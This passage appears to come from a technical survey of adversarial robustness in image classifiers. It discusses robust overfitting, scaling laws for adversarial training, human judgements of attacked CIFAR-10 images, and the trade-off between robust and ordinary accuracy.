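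In 2022, Binghui Li and co-authors proved that a moderately overparameterised ReLU network can robustly fit well-separated training data. But they also proved that, for some data distributions, low robust error on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension d, even if a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly. That linear classifier may pass very close to many inputs, and a boundary that stays away from all of them may have to bend too often for a smaller network to represent. If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on k instead. These are worst-case results, and nobody knows how close photographs come to the worst case.

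### Fitting noise costs more under attack

The law of robustness does not apply to networks that leave the noise unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training before the network fits the noise, and cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) as support.

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training overfits in a way that ordinary training usually does not. Late in training, robust test error rises while ordinary test error does not. They called this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy jumped just after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100, and then fell. Rice and colleagues reported that stopping training at the best point matched the gains of nearly all newer training methods of the time.

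In linear regression, fitted noise can do little harm on ordinary inputs and much more under attack. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, label noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes a typical new prediction by only about 0.1. But the weights that absorb the noise form a vector of length about 10, so an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 (about 2% of its length) in that vector's direction changes the prediction by 1.

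Yifan Hao and Tong Zhang proved a general version in 2024. Whenever overfitting is benign for ordinary error, the minimum-norm fit is vulnerable to attack, even if the true rule is robust. They found the same in two-layer networks in the lazy regime. Konstantin Donhauser and co-authors showed in 2021 that an exact fit can increase robust error even without label noise. In their linear regression and classification problems, a ridge penalty that prevents an exact fit gives lower robust error.

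These theorems make robust overfitting less surprising, but they do not fully explain it. They mostly concern models fitted to unaltered inputs, whereas Rice's group trained deep networks on adversarial examples.

### How far scale has taken robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves with scale. They adversarially trained residual networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the resulting loss with

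loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

With good generated images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, beat it by about one point.

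Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. It used 300 million generated images, so nd is about 900 billion, which is thousands of times the number of weights in the network. If the law of robustness applies to these images, the network can be smooth only because it does not fit the noise in its data.

The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their largest runs took somewhat over 10²¹. Extrapolating by a factor of almost a billion is unreliable, and a better architecture or training method could change the curve.

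As of late 2026, the highest published robust accuracies appear to be about 75% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, still listed the 73.71% network first for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. A modified version of that network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues measured 74.97% under AutoAttack for their largest transformer.

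On ImageNet, attacks usually change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the leading network in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking has a robust accuracy of 62.12%. Two papers outside that ranking report higher accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives 71.0% for a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* gives 71.54%.

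Bubeck and Sellke speculated that good robust networks for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion weights. They assumed 14 million training images, so the standard set of 1.28 million would need roughly a tenth as many weights. Networks with about 200 million weights now exceed 60% robust accuracy, so useful robustness does not seem to require that many.

All these networks were trained adversarially. The results show that more data and larger networks make adversarial training more effective, but not that they would make an ordinarily trained network robust. The bias account may therefore still be right about ordinary training.

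### What people see

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attacks make the images hard for people to classify too. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, they were right on about 64% of them, 25 percentage points less than on the original versions. If people would correctly classify all the attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%.

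Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or turned it into something else. These images don't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, since the true label has changed. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The match between the human estimate and the projected ceiling of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people were on the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The number of invalid images also depends on the network, because an attack on a fragile network can succeed without changing anything a person would notice.

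A network can have high robust accuracy without classifying images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks confidently labelled differently, and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed.

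That figure had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice. A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual by design, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

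### Whether robustness costs ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors argued in 2019 that robustness can require some loss of accuracy. In their example, one feature matches the label 95% of the time and no permitted attack can reverse it. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label but together almost determine it, and an attacker can reverse that relation. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. But any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

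A classifier can reach 99% accuracy only by following the weak features in most of the 5% of cases where the first feature is wrong. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose first feature is right, the result looks exactly like one of those cases, so the classifier follows the weak features again and is usually wrong. More data or a larger network would not change this.

Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors replied in 2020 that real image classes are further apart than this example assumes. In CIFAR-10, even the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, whereas attacks of 8/255 on both images could close a gap of only 0.06. So some function is perfectly accurate and robust on those images. But separation between a finite set of images does not prove that the classes themselves are separated, and Bartoldson and colleagues'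 invalid images suggest that they sometimes are not. Such a function may also be too complicated for a network of practical size, as in the worst cases of Li and co-authors.

More data does not always remove the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robust training, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only cause. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple models extra data can widen the gap in ordinary error between robust and standard classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can improve a robust model's ordinary accuracy, reduce it, or produce double descent. In Tsipras's example, a larger training set could reduce ordinary accuracy by making it clearer which features a robust model must ignore.

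In practice, robustness still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where he had figures for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks' ordinary accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, so the real gap there may be larger.

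Some of this loss of ordinary accuracy seems avoidable, because the changes that helped most in Wu and colleagues' experiments raised both ordinary and robust accuracy. A larger transformer and five times as many passes through the data raised ordinary accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Doubling the training penalty on instability from its best value lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%, so in that range giving up ordinary accuracy did not improve robustness.
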